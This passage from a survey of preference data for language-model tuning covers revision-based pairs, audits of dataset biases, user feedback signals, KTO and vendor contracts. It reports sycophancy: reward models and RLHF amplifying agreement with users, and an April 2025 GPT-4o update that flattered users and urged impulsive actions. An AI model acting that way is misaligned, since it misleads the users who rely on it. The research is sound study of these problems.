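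Three annotators first marked 100 responses and explained their marks in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons to like a passage and 19 reasons to dislike one. The reasons to dislike a passage include factual errors, misrepresentation of the source, wordiness, an unsuitable tone, a lack of depth and disagreement with what it says.

Four new annotators then highlighted passages in both responses, ticked reasons for each passage and chose the better response. The data covers 277 responses, with 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones. Annotators ticked an average of 3.8 reasons per passage. The passages were about 80 words long, so many covered more than one sentence.

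Llama then revised each response, working from left to right and dealing with one disliked passage at a time. It could see the source document and all of the annotator's feedback, and it could change nearby text to keep the response coherent. The researchers discarded and regenerated chains in which a step changed too much. The result is a series of versions:

$$a^0 \rightarrow a^1 \rightarrow a^2 \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow a^*$$

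The original is $a^0$ and the fully revised response is $a^*$. Each version forms a preference pair with the one before it. If an annotator dislikes the first and last sentences of response A about bread, the chain has three versions and two pairs:

| Version | Change | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| $a^0$ | None | |
| $a^1$ | Gives the right cause in the first sentence | $a^1$ over $a^0$ |
| $a^2$ | Deletes the last sentence | $a^2$ over $a^1$ |

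Intermediate versions can also contradict themselves. In this example, the first sentence of $a^1$ gives starch as the cause, while the last still gives dry air. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a version in the middle of a chain may be worse than the original for this kind of reason, but training still treats every step as an improvement.

### Are ten pairs worth ten times as much as one?

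Annotators took 455 seconds to mark and compare two responses, and 419 seconds when they only compared them. The difference is surprisingly small, given that they marked about ten passages and ticked some 40 reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that people already have to work out what they like and dislike to compare such long responses, so recording it adds little effort. The marking may also have made the final choice quicker.

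Each item yields one pair from the comparison and an average of 4.7 pairs from the disliked passages in each response:

$$1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4 \text{ pairs}, \qquad \frac{455}{10.4} \approx 44 \text{ seconds per pair}$$

A comparison alone takes 419 seconds per pair, so marking appears to be more than nine times as fast. The researchers warn against simply counting pairs, and their models trained on revisions did not use the comparison.

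The pairs from one chain are far from independent because they share a prompt, an annotator and most of their text. They therefore contain far less information than the same number of separate comparisons, as do the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses. Nobody has checked whether each rewritten version is better than the last.

The number of pairs mattered little. Training on all 1,303 stepwise pairs produced an Elo score only 14 points higher than training on a sample of 277, a difference well within the margin of error.

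### Results of tuning on each kind of pair

Four people made 263 comparisons of seven models' responses to 40 new prompts, and a judge model based on GPT-4 made 2,898 comparisons of the models on 138 prompts. The intervals show the plausible range for each model's difference from the best one in the human evaluation.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the difference | Elo, judge model |
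|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Imitation of full rewrites | | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edit ($a^1$ over $a^0$) | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrite ($a^*$ over $a^0$) | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Sample of stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | | 1629 |

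By the Elo formula, a lead of 169 points means people would prefer the model trained on stepwise edits to the one trained on comparisons about 73% of the time. The interval for this lead barely excludes zero, because each of the 21 pairings of models received only about 13 human comparisons. The gap was larger and much clearer in the judge model's judgments, but these may be biased, for example toward longer responses. In one published example, the revision lengthened a point about nacho toppings by adding more explanation of why diners want their chips well covered.

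With 277 pairs each, stepwise edits and full rewrites scored almost the same with human judges, at 1620 and 1612. With the judge model, full rewrites led by 22 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of the time, but the interval for that lead includes zero. Isolating one fault per pair therefore had no clear benefit over fixing all the faults at once. A full rewrite is also simpler to produce, since the reviser can make all the changes in one step.

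The relevant gain to weigh against the 9% of extra annotation time is the one from comparisons (1465) to stepwise edits (1634). CH-Wang and colleagues mention the rise from 1612 to 1634 when they weigh the benefits, but both of those models learned from marked passages.

They also suggest that marking a single passage per response might be enough, because the sample of stepwise edits did well. The first-edit model is a closer test, and it scored about 95 points lower than the model trained on the sample. The sampled edits came from different places in the responses and often started from versions that Llama had already improved. The first edits always dealt with the earliest disliked passage, so the model may have learned little from them about the rest of a response. Asking annotators to mark the worst passage instead might work better, but the experiment did not test this.

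### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment's largest gap is that it trained no model on revisions made without human marks. Llama might have improved its responses almost as much if the researchers had just asked it to fix them. In the CLAIR experiments, GPT-4 Turbo's revisions were useful without any marks, although it was correcting a weaker model. To measure the value of the marks, researchers would need to compare revisions based on human marks with unguided revisions and with revisions based on a model's marks. They could also keep the marks but remove the ticked reasons to test whether those reasons help.

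The training procedures also differed. The comparison model started from the original Llama and used DPO. The models trained on revisions started from the version that had learned to imitate full rewrites, and used APO-down, a form of Anchored Preference Optimization that lowers the likelihood of both responses. The different starting point alone probably explains little, because imitation left the human Elo score almost unchanged. The researchers also tried four losses for each type of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data, so they did not force an unsuitable loss on the comparisons. Still, imitation may have prepared the model to benefit more from preference training.

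All the datasets were very small. Noisy comparisons are useful mainly in large numbers, so a test with 277 pairs may favor revisions, whose differences in quality are more deliberate. The test does not show which method would work better with tens of thousands of pairs, or whether the gains in an 8-billion-parameter model would carry over to a leading model.

### When annotators mark different passages

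All four annotators judged the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa 0.47), but hardly at all on the exact passages to mark or the reasons to tick. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this is not active disagreement. They had not asked annotators to mark every strength and weakness, so an annotator might leave out a mark but accept it if shown it by someone else. The researchers therefore treat the variation as information about the range of people's preferences.

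This explanation is plausible, especially since Wu's annotators also chose different boundaries but mostly agreed about which sentences had errors. However, voluntary omissions cannot fully explain low overlap in general. When two groups marked errors in summaries for *Real-World Summarization* (2025), their marks overlapped by only about 0.28 to 0.34, and by 0.11 to 0.20 when the type of error also had to match.

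A simple test would be to show annotators one another's marks, mixed with some random ones, and ask which they accept. If they accepted most of the real marks, a developer could safely combine several people's feedback. If they rejected many, each chain of revisions would reflect one person's taste. Averaging over many chains might still teach the model preferences that most annotators share, but 277 responses marked by four people is a small sample for this.

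### When DPO fails on stepwise pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues found that training on stepwise edits with DPO could make the model degenerate catastrophically. They note that others have seen such failures when the two texts in a pair are very similar, for example through likelihood displacement. APO-down worked best for every kind of revision pair, perhaps because the model had already learned to imitate the full rewrites, so the chosen versions were no longer better than what it could write.

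The Bradley-Terry model estimates how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it. A chain of revisions also lacks these frequencies, because Llama's revision is always labelled as better than the version before it. Correcting a dangerous error therefore produces the same label as removing a wordy phrase. The annotators' reasons could help distinguish the two, but the experiment used them only to guide the rewriting, not in the losses.

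## Audits of the biases in finished datasets

Most preference datasets record which response won but not why. To find out what a model could learn from them, researchers have to infer the reasons from the choices. They can relate the choices to measurable features such as length, or rewrite a response to change one feature and see whether a trained model's preference changes. They can also use software to find the features that matter without deciding in advance what to look for.

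### Why a correlation with length can mislead

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, with one correct answer in each pair. In 70 pairs the correct answer is the longer one, because the more knowledgeable model also tends to write more. Annotators ignore length and pick the correct answer 90% of the time. The longer answer then wins 63 of those 70 pairs and 3 of the other 30, for a total of 66 out of 100. Someone who compared only word counts with the annotators' choices would wrongly conclude that annotators reward length.

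An auditor who knows which answers are correct can check whether annotators reward length. Annotators who did would pick the correct answer more often when it was longer. Here they pick it equally often whether it is longer or shorter, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they reward length.

A regression can make this kind of adjustment for many features at once:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_k w_k z_k + \gamma\,\ell$$

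Here $p$ is the probability that annotators choose the first response, $z_k$ is how much more of feature $k$ it has than the second, and $\ell$ is how much longer it is. Each weight estimates the effect of one feature when the others stay the same. However, a regression can only adjust for measured features. If correctness is missing from the example, $\gamma$ will be positive.

Such a correlation still matters for training, because a reward model that always scored the longer answer higher would match the annotators' choices on 66 of the 100 pairs without taking factual accuracy into account.

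### Rewriting one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used rewriting to separate features that normally occur together. GPT-4o rewrote responses to add length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user or vague claims, then rewrote each new version to remove the added feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that GPT-4o's own style would affect both.

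The study tested three judge models and four reward models. The reward models were all trained on Skywork, a collection of open preference datasets. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Skew is how often a model prefers the version with the added feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. A model can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if people prefer the flattering version in half of the pairs and the model prefers it in the other half, both have a skew of 50% but they disagree on every pair.

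The reward models scored the version with lists higher 89.5% of the time. People usually preferred the lists too, so the models' scores conflicted with people's choices on only 12.6% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted on more than half of the pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response used a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The researchers suggest that reward models turn slight biases in the data into strong preferences. This is plausible, but some of the preferences could come from the language models the reward models were built on.

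### Finding features automatically

Both methods require researchers to guess which features matter. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes data with a few active features at a time. They converted each response in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. The autoencoder learned 32 features that describe these differences, with about four active in a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature in words after looking at five pairs with high values of that feature, and another model checked the description on 300 new pairs. A regression then estimated how each feature affected the choice between responses, adjusting for length.

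The table gives some of the results. Each figure is the change in how often a response wins when it has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
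| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Some of these preferences conflict. Chatbot Arena's users often voted for a toxic response over a correct refusal, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred refusals. A developer who combines the two datasets therefore trains on contradictory preferences. Averages can also hide disagreement within a dataset. Community Alignment's annotators strongly prefer bullet points overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs.

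The features explain much of what annotators chose, achieving about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. In 60% of cases, at least one active feature matched the reason an annotator had written, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method probably can't detect correctness, so the researchers left out questions with objectively right answers, such as math and coding problems.

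*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a similar aim but summarizes a dataset as a list of written principles. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, the autoencoder found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the votes against refusals, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF in an early audit, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, then used a regression to relate these features to the annotators' choices. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences had one of the strongest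 effects, but truthfulness also helped.

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a judge model assess the user's claims as well as how much each response agreed with them. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

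| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Both responses were equally agreeable in the remaining pairs. Excluding these ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

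The researchers conclude that human feedback does not simply reward flattery. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much weaker when the user's moral or personal claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its gap was largest where the user needed correcting. Its voters may pick the response they personally like, whereas Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, and the researchers didn't adjust the gaps for other features such as length. Some groups may contain little more than 100 pairs, so small gaps like −2.3 could be due to chance.

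If most users in a dataset are right, agreeing with them is usually justified, but a reward model trained on that data could learn to score agreement highly whether or not the user is right.

### Citations in scientific answers

Citations are supposed to help readers check an answer, but they can also make it look more trustworthy than it is. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied how citations relate to experts' choices. The researchers searched widely but found only two suitable datasets. In SciArena, 102 researchers compared answers from 23 models, and 12,249 of their comparisons met the study's requirements. ResearchQA supplied only 169 comparisons by people with PhD-level expertise, all between the same two models. Annotators in both projects could consult the cited sources.

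The study measures the diversity of citations by their entropy:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of a response's citations that go to source $i$. Four citations to four different papers have an entropy of 2. If three of the four go to the same paper, it falls to 0.81.

Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates overall effects while letting some of them vary between groups. For SciArena, the groups included the model that wrote each response, the subject and the type of question. Grouping by model matters because a strong model might cite more papers but win for other reasons. The table shows how a response's chance of winning changes when it has one standard deviation more of each feature than the other response.

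| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 points | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatches between citations and reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2, not significant | +21.4 |
| Content that the other response lacks | +4.2 | Not significant |

People preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. These findings are compatible, because citing the same papers repeatedly can raise the number of citations without changing their entropy. Four papers cited twice each have the same entropy as four papers cited once each, so annotators may have disliked the repetition.

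The larger effects in ResearchQA are less reliable because the sample was small and the regression did not adjust for which of the two models wrote each response. If one model wrote better answers that were also longer and cited more varied sources, the regression could attribute that model's wins to length and citations. The example with 100 factual questions has the same problem.

Hou and colleagues also tested four judge models, which could not open the sources. On SciArena, all four favored diverse citations more strongly than people did (5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8). In a rewriting test on ResearchQA, the researchers changed only the reference list of one response. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer that response. Every judge penalized random past years more than impossible future ones, so it is unclear whether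 they were checking the citations' validity.

Hou and colleagues argue that annotation instructions often don't state the criteria for a good response, especially when the annotators are experts. Developers expect the reward model to learn the criteria from the experts' choices. But an expert in a hurry may trust an answer because it cites many different papers, and the recorded choice looks the same as one made after reading them. They recommend writing down criteria for citations and giving annotators tools that show the relevant passage in each source.

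The proposal is sensible, but the study didn't compare different instructions, so it can't show that vague ones caused these preferences. Annotators in ResearchQA appear to have penalized mismatched citations, which good instructions would require.

### Whose preferences the data contains

An audit of the choices also needs to cover who made them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three datasets.

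| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Countries with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | US and UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |

HH-RLHF does not identify which annotator made each choice, so nobody can check whether groups of annotators differed. PRISM, released in 2024, does identify them. It recruited a much more varied group of people and encouraged them to discuss contentious topics such as abortion and religion. Community Alignment, a Meta dataset, also has choices from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement about the same responses.

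Recruiting varied people won't capture their different preferences if the responses they choose from are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every response is secular, their choices can't show this difference.

The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries to see how common the problem is. For each of 20 everyday prompts, people picked one of four responses, three of which the researchers had chosen to represent different values. These values ranged from traditional and religious to secular on one scale, and from physical and economic security to individual self-expression on another. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the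 same prompts in English, their responses were almost all on the secular and self-expression side, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Sampling more responses is an inefficient solution. Sets of four responses from the same model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. If each response independently had the same chance $q$ of being traditional, then

$$1-(1-q)^4 = 0.15, \qquad q \approx 0.04$$

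A developer would need about 23 responses per prompt to include a traditional one 60% of the time, and more if some prompts almost never produce one. Choosing words more randomly didn't reliably help, because it can change the wording without changing the values.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four responses at once and told it to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. This method raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a response that emphasized security from 30% to 53%.

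They then tested whether models could learn from the more varied responses. A judge model chose the response to each PRISM prompt that best fit one of the four values, and the researchers used these choices to tune two Llama models. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, tuning barely moved the models toward the chosen value. With varied responses from a single model, the judge preferred the tuned model's responses to the original model's about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge simulated the preferences and graded the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these values from the varied responses, but it doesn't show that real users would be more satisfied.

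Community Alignment used this method for three of the four responses to each opening prompt. Movva and colleagues found that its responses differ mainly in topics and values, whereas PRISM's differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. The method may also explain the strong preference against sustainability in Community Alignment. Its annotators are unlikely to be hostile to the topic, since three quarters of them describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. A reward model could still learn to penalize it even when a user asks about it.

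### Preventing a bias or correcting it later

Developers can prevent some biases when they collect the data and correct others afterwards. The table summarizes the options and the tests of them.

| Bias | During collection | After collection | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Match lengths or make minimal edits | Add pairs in which a padded response loses | Bharadwaj and colleagues: disagreement with people fell by 3.4 points |
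| Formatting | Use the same format for both responses | Add pairs in which a response with unneeded lists loses | Bharadwaj and colleagues: disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% |
| Citations | State the criteria and show the source passages | Adjust for citation habits | Hou and colleagues tested neither |
| Agreement with the user | Recruit more representative annotators | Rebalance valid and invalid claims | Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested neither |
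| Votes against refusals | Tell annotators when a refusal is right | Reverse the labels | Movva and colleagues: reversing labels greatly improved safety |
| Missing values | Ask for varied responses | None, because the data has no relevant pairs | Zhang and colleagues: varied responses made the values learnable |

Matching the lengths of chosen and rejected responses stops a reward model from learning that longer is better, but teaching it that padding is bad requires pairs in which the padded response is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues created such pairs by taking pairs in which neither response had a given feature and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. Training on them, along with ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs, reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed their scores on RewardBench.

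The correction worked best for vagueness and jargon. It went too far for lists and for agreement with the user, where disagreement with people's preferences rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in the rejected response, so a reward model can learn to penalize it everywhere, even when people like it. Developers should measure people's preferences before deciding to correct a feature.

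Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena labels in which users had most clearly preferred an unsafe response to a refusal. The reward model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other skills did not get worse. But the reversed labels record what the developer thinks users should have preferred instead of what they did prefer. That substitution is easier to defend for dangerous requests than for matters of taste.

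Instructions to annotators could prevent some of these problems with less effort. HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, had annotators favor the shorter of two equally good responses. None of the audits compared the same annotation task with and without such a rule.

### The effect on a tuned model

An audit can't show how much a bias in the data will change a language model tuned on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the preference labels they audited, and the corrections for length, formatting and refusals were tested only on reward models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how preference optimization changes a model's tendency to endorse users' false beliefs.

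The same reward model can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on how developers use it. Sharma and colleagues studied the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, whose training data included HH-RLHF. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes less often. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on their work became more biased. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so human preferences can't be its only source.

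To measure the effect of a bias, researchers would need to tune the same model on the original data and on a corrected version. But an audit might not reveal what to correct, since Blank and colleagues found no examples of sycophancy in the delta pairs that made Olmo 3 more sycophantic.

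## Collection inside products and by paid workforces

Companies that run chatbots can get preference data from their users, who judge responses for free, or from paid contractors, who follow written instructions. Users know what they meant by a prompt, but nobody tells them what counts as a good response.

### Signals from users

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to each response. Some occasionally offer two responses and ask the user which is better. Lambert gives an example from ChatGPT in which the two responses were nearly the same, so the choice between them would have been mostly noise.

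Users also react without being asked. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists several such signals, including whether a user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. It chooses heart emojis. Few users leave them, but a large product still collects enough. Their meaning is clear, and they correlate with longer-term measures such as how many users stay.

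Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta tried five user signals for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes, leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. Only the predictions of replies and thumbs-up were reliable enough to keep, and the team used them to select responses for the model to imitate. The main reward in reinforcement learning came from comparisons by trained annotators, because user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

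Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are noisy partly because nearly every rating comes from a different person, so differences between strict and lenient users don't cancel out. Another reason is that most users never rate a response, and those who do may not be typical.

| | Blunt response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 90 (1% of satisfied users) | 240 (3%) |
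| Thumbs-down | 50 (5% of dissatisfied users) | 100 (5%) |
| Share of thumbs that are up | 64% | 71% |

When users rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a flattering response can score better than a blunt one that satisfies more people, because flattered users are more likely to leave a rating. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not correct this.

### Training on single thumbs

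A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one response, so it doesn't produce the preference pair that DPO needs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can use these single ratings. The method is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and usually feel losses more strongly.

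Let $r$ be the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, the same quantity that DPO uses. The loss depends on which thumb the response received:

$$\text{up: } \lambda_D\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big) \qquad \text{down: } \lambda_U\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big)$$

Here $z_0$ is the reference point, $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights of desirable and undesirable responses. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, $z_0$ is 2 and both weights are 1. A response with a thumbs-up has a loss of 0.5 when $r$ is 2 and 0.27 when $r$ is 12. If the response had a thumbs-down instead, its loss when $r$ is 12 would be 0.73, so training would lower its probability.

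The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. To estimate it with little compute, Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, average $r$ over these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative. If the model makes all friendly text more likely, $z_0$ rises along with $r$ and the loss hardly falls, so the model has to learn what made the particular response good.

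The two weights correct for unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers recommend giving desirable responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. If there are ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, each thumbs-up would count 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down.

KTO also handles surprising labels differently from DPO. With $\beta$ at 0.1, KTO corrects a thumbs-up response whose $r$ is 30 below the reference point less than a fifth as much as one at the reference point. DPO corrects nearly twice as much when the chosen response's $r$ is 30 below the rejected response's as when the two are equal. KTO therefore largely ignores ratings that users clicked by mistake, but it may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from.

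In the experiments, KTO did at least as well as DPO. The researchers tuned Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The model solved 39.0% of the problems before preference training, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. When KTO used only one response per prompt, the model still solved 50.0%. In another test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO outperformed DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable responses.

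The advantage was smaller in a test on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and judged by volunteers. One model was tuned with KTO on only one response per prompt. GPT-4 preferred its responses to those in the dataset 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a model tuned with DPO. The difference is within the margin of error, but KTO used 72% less data.

Ethayarajh and colleagues derived these labels from existing comparisons rather than from thumbs clicked in a product, marking every chosen response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable. The results show that training can work without pairs, but the data did not include ratings from users who click only when a response flatters them. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) has since adapted KTO to models that generate text by diffusion.

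### Arena's votes on websites

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects complete preference pairs from users, who vote without knowing which models they are comparing. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) presented 6,858 such votes on websites and games that coding models had built, and released 6,390 of them.

The dataset includes only votes by users who had spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes with the two websites. It excludes ties, websites that failed to build, and pairs whose code differed by less than 5% of characters. The minimum time removes votes cast at a glance, and the maximum probably removes people who left the page open. However, a user can click around for a minute without finding a broken button, and the upper limit may also exclude the most thorough testers. Removing ties also makes users look more decided than they were.

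Judge models predicted these votes only moderately well. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with users 65.6% of the time when it read the code, and 69.1% when it also saw a recording of an AI agent using each website. A reward model trained on 20,160 earlier votes improved from 68.2% to 70.2% with the recordings. Each pair has only one vote, so it is unclear how many of the remaining disagreements are model errors and how many reflect tastes that another user wouldn't share.

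### Whether choices track engagement

Companies often want to know what people will keep using, which may differ from what they prefer in a comparison. Meta's project provides the most direct evidence that the two are related. Its annotators compared responses by how engaging they were, and the company then tested each new model on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight models released after launch increased both the breadth and depth of engagement, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

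These tests measured whole updates, so they can't isolate the effect of the comparisons. Nie and colleagues also changed the training data between versions and attribute a significant part of the engagement to image generation. Longer use also doesn't show that people benefited, since a user may reply within ten minutes because the character was charming or because it misunderstood the question.

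Language models are poor at predicting what engages people. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked answers by votes within each question, since a popular question brings more votes to all its answers. They then asked language models to write answers for four levels of engagement.

The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning to reach a higher level. Among real answers, votes rose mainly with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and fell slightly with explicit reasoning. A rule that predicted the intended level of the models' answers had a correlation between −0.10 and −0.04 with votes on real answers. A judge model that stands in for users could therefore favor careful explanations that most readers skip. But people voting on a public forum reward entertainment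 as well as usefulness, and someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form may want the careful explanation. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as a sign of engagement, not a direct measure of preference.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A product's users can like a harmful trait, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

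OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

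For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores it 3 points below. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the honest response leads by $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. If the weight is 0.4, it trails by 0.2, and training begins to favor flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

The company's tests before release gave mostly good results. Automated evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, which is much the same feedback that the new reward signal relied on. If users like flattery, a more flattering model would score better on both the trial and the reward signal.

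The tests OpenAI required before release did not include one for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to check for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavior problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when user data look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its user trials, consider an early test phase for volunteers, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

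OpenAI's account shows that the company added the thumbs signal and that its tests missed the problem, but not how much the signal contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", writes that each change "may have played a part", and thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was more definite, saying the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with every change except the thumbs signal, and again with only that signal. It has published no such experiment.

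It is unclear whether the thumbs-based reward was new. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, believed the update was the first to use one, but OpenAI's first statement mentions thumbs feedback as part of how it teaches its models in general. Lowe also called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

### Buying comparisons from a vendor

Developers who want more control over the judgments usually hire a data company that recruits and manages annotators. Lambert describes the process from the buyer's side. Good vendors have more demand than they can meet, so they favor large or famous customers, sometimes with discounts on the first batches, and newcomers may have to wait. Some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing the data.

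After signing a contract, the buyer and vendor write detailed instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases. The vendor then schedules its annotators. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the buyer must reserve annotators' time weeks ahead and can't easily postpone if the model isn't ready.

In Lambert's example of a small contract, costing about $500,000, the vendor delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer trains on each batch, checks the results and corrects the instructions. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more data from them than from later batches. By week four or five, the data should visibly improve the model.

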